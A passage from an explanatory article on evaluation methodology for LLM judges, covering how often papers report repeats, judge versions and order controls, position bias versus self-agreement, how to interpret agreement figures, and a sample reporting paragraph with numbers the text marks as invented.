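| States the number of items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Fixes the judge's version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of responses | 15.9% |

Anand gives two denominators for these rates, 227 papers in the text and 92 in the table's caption. The rates fit 227, since 45.8% and 19.8% correspond to 104 and 45 papers out of 227 but to no whole number of papers out of 92. An earlier draw of 120 papers produced rates of 45.7% and 20.7%, which do fit 92, so the caption is probably left over from that draw.

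A person checked the model's coding by coding 30 of the papers without seeing its answers. The person counted five papers that repeated the evaluation and the model counted six, and they disagreed on only one paper. The true share of papers that repeated the evaluation may be below 19.8%, because the model also counted papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of the responses. The coding was less dependable on other questions. The person found a fixed judge version in 73% of the 30 papers and the model in 53%, and Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67% for papers that report uncertainty.

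Reviews of related research found similar gaps. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* examined 246 radiology studies and found that 27.6% gave the exact model version and 41.1% gave the full prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

These details matter because many claimed improvements are small. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. All 17 were below 0.54 points, Anand's minimum detectable difference for one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. The improvements may still be real, because the threshold also allows for a change of judge.

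### Published minimums

Three papers recommend a minimum number of runs.

| Recommendation | Runs | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, before using a judge | 3 or more | 0 |
| Ayyagari, for a leaderboard entry | 5 or more | 0 |
| Yagubyan, minimum standard | 10 or more | 0 |
| Yagubyan, for publication | 20 | 0 |
| Yagubyan, for a leaderboard or model release | 50 | not stated |

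Ayyagari presents five as a practical compromise between cost and credibility, and concedes that it reveals little about a single item.

Yagubyan recommends a minimum of ten runs at temperature 0, but bases this on runs at temperature 1, where 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time. At temperature 0, the same two judges had average flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, so a single run matched the majority about 95% of the time. Ten runs could still help find exceptions, such as one question on which GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50%. Elsewhere in the paper, Yagubyan suggests three to five runs at temperature 0.

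Yagubyan's case for 20 runs is weaker. It is based on two findings: different judges often disagree, and judges pick a winner even when they score two responses almost equally. Both are reasons to use a second judge or a second kind of question, but neither implies a particular number of runs. The 50-run tier is based on the unstable questions in the same experiment at temperature 1.

### High self-agreement with severe position bias

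Identical repeats can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, such as the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their June 2026 study covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, with detailed self-agreement results for 17 judges. The table shows four of those 17. Self-agreement is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs on MT-Bench, and position bias is how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%.

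| Judge | Self-agreement | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen had both the highest self-agreement and the largest position bias of all the judges. A team that reran it with the responses in one fixed order would have seen almost no disagreement between runs, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench items. JudgeBench items have objectively correct answers, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever they differed.

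Net position bias can also understate the effect of order. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its changes nearly canceled out. Some of those changes were probably ordinary noise, since MiniMax's self-agreement was lower. A report should therefore give both the net bias and the share of verdicts that changed.

The same study shows why the formula for agreement matters. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge matching human verdicts 85% of the time on MT-Bench has a Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the 85% excludes but kappa apparently includes.

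### Checking "three runs, 95% agreement"

Suppose a team reports only "three runs, 95% agreement" for a judge with two possible verdicts. The percentage has at least three plausible meanings.

| Meaning of 95% | Items with mixed verdicts | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs agree on 95% of items | 5% | 3.3% |
| 95% of pairs of runs agree | 7.5% | 5% |
| 95% of runs match their item's majority | 15% | 10% |

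The judge in the last row is three times as unstable as the one in the first. The number of items also matters, because more items narrow the confidence interval. If all three runs agreed on 19 of 20 items, the 95% interval for the unanimous share is 75% to nearly 100%. If they agreed on 190 of 200, it is 91% to 98%.

The balance of verdicts also matters. If 95% of pairs agree, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.90 when the verdicts are evenly divided but only 0.14 when the judge passes 97% of items.

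If the team confirms that all three runs agreed on 190 of 200 randomly chosen items, and that no replies came from a cache, we can conclude that two runs disagree on roughly 3% of such items. If the changes go either way at random, the pass rate over 200 items is also fairly steady, typically moving by about 1.3 percentage points between runs.

The claim leaves several things unknown:

- whether any particular item is stable, since three identical verdicts are weak evidence
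- whether the verdicts are correct
- whether they would change with the order of the responses or the wording of the prompt
- whether another judge would reach the same conclusion, which limits what one judge can establish however many items it scores
- whether the result will hold after the provider updates the model.

Three runs also can't show whether the instability is spread across all items or concentrated in a few. If five items in 100 get mixed verdicts, every item could have a flip rate of 1.7%, or about 93 items could never change while the other seven get either verdict with equal probability. A fourth run would help to distinguish these cases. Among items with mixed verdicts across the four runs, about 3% would split two to two in the first case, compared with 43% in the second.

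High agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is correct either. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on judges' raw scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between judge and humans was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people score a small sample, using their scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the results. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

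### Two published stability claims

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools. One judge's agreement with the reference answers on 3,771 records varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures. The paper treats this as an upper bound on the judge's variation between runs, but many more verdicts could have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If 10% of the records (about 377) switched between right and wrong at random, the total would typically move by only about 19 records, or 0.5 points. Establishing a bound requires comparing the verdicts on each record between runs.

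*PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark on public policy, tested stability by scoring ten items three times each. Each time, two judges drawn from a pool scored the item, and a third was added if their scores differed by more than one point. The paper concludes that this procedure effectively reduces variation between runs. Ten items are too few to support a broad claim, because even if all ten had been perfectly steady, as many as 26% of similar items might not be. The test also used the averaged scores of a changing panel, so it doesn't show how consistent any single judge is.

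### A model reporting paragraph

The following paragraph uses invented numbers and covers a pilot and the evaluation that followed it.

> Judge J (version 2026-11-03, accessed November 9–11, 2026) compared responses from Systems X and Y at temperature 1, with low reasoning and a limit of 2,000 output tokens. The pilot used 200 comparisons drawn at random from the evaluation's 2,000, with three runs in each order, for 1,200 calls. Response caching was off, and every reply had a different identifier. Six replies (0.5%) had no valid verdict and count as a separate category. Two runs in the same order disagreed 6.0% of the time (95% interval 4.0% to 8.3%, resampling whole comparisons), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90. Reversing the order changed the majority verdict on 22 comparisons (11%), and the judge chose the first response in 53% of verdicts that named a winner. The full evaluation used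 one run in each order, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. With ties worth half a win, System X scored 54.1% (52.1% to 56.1%, resampling comparisons). The final verdict matched the human label on 78 of 100 randomly chosen comparisons (69% to 86%). These results apply only to this judge and prompt. The appendix contains the full prompt and every reply.
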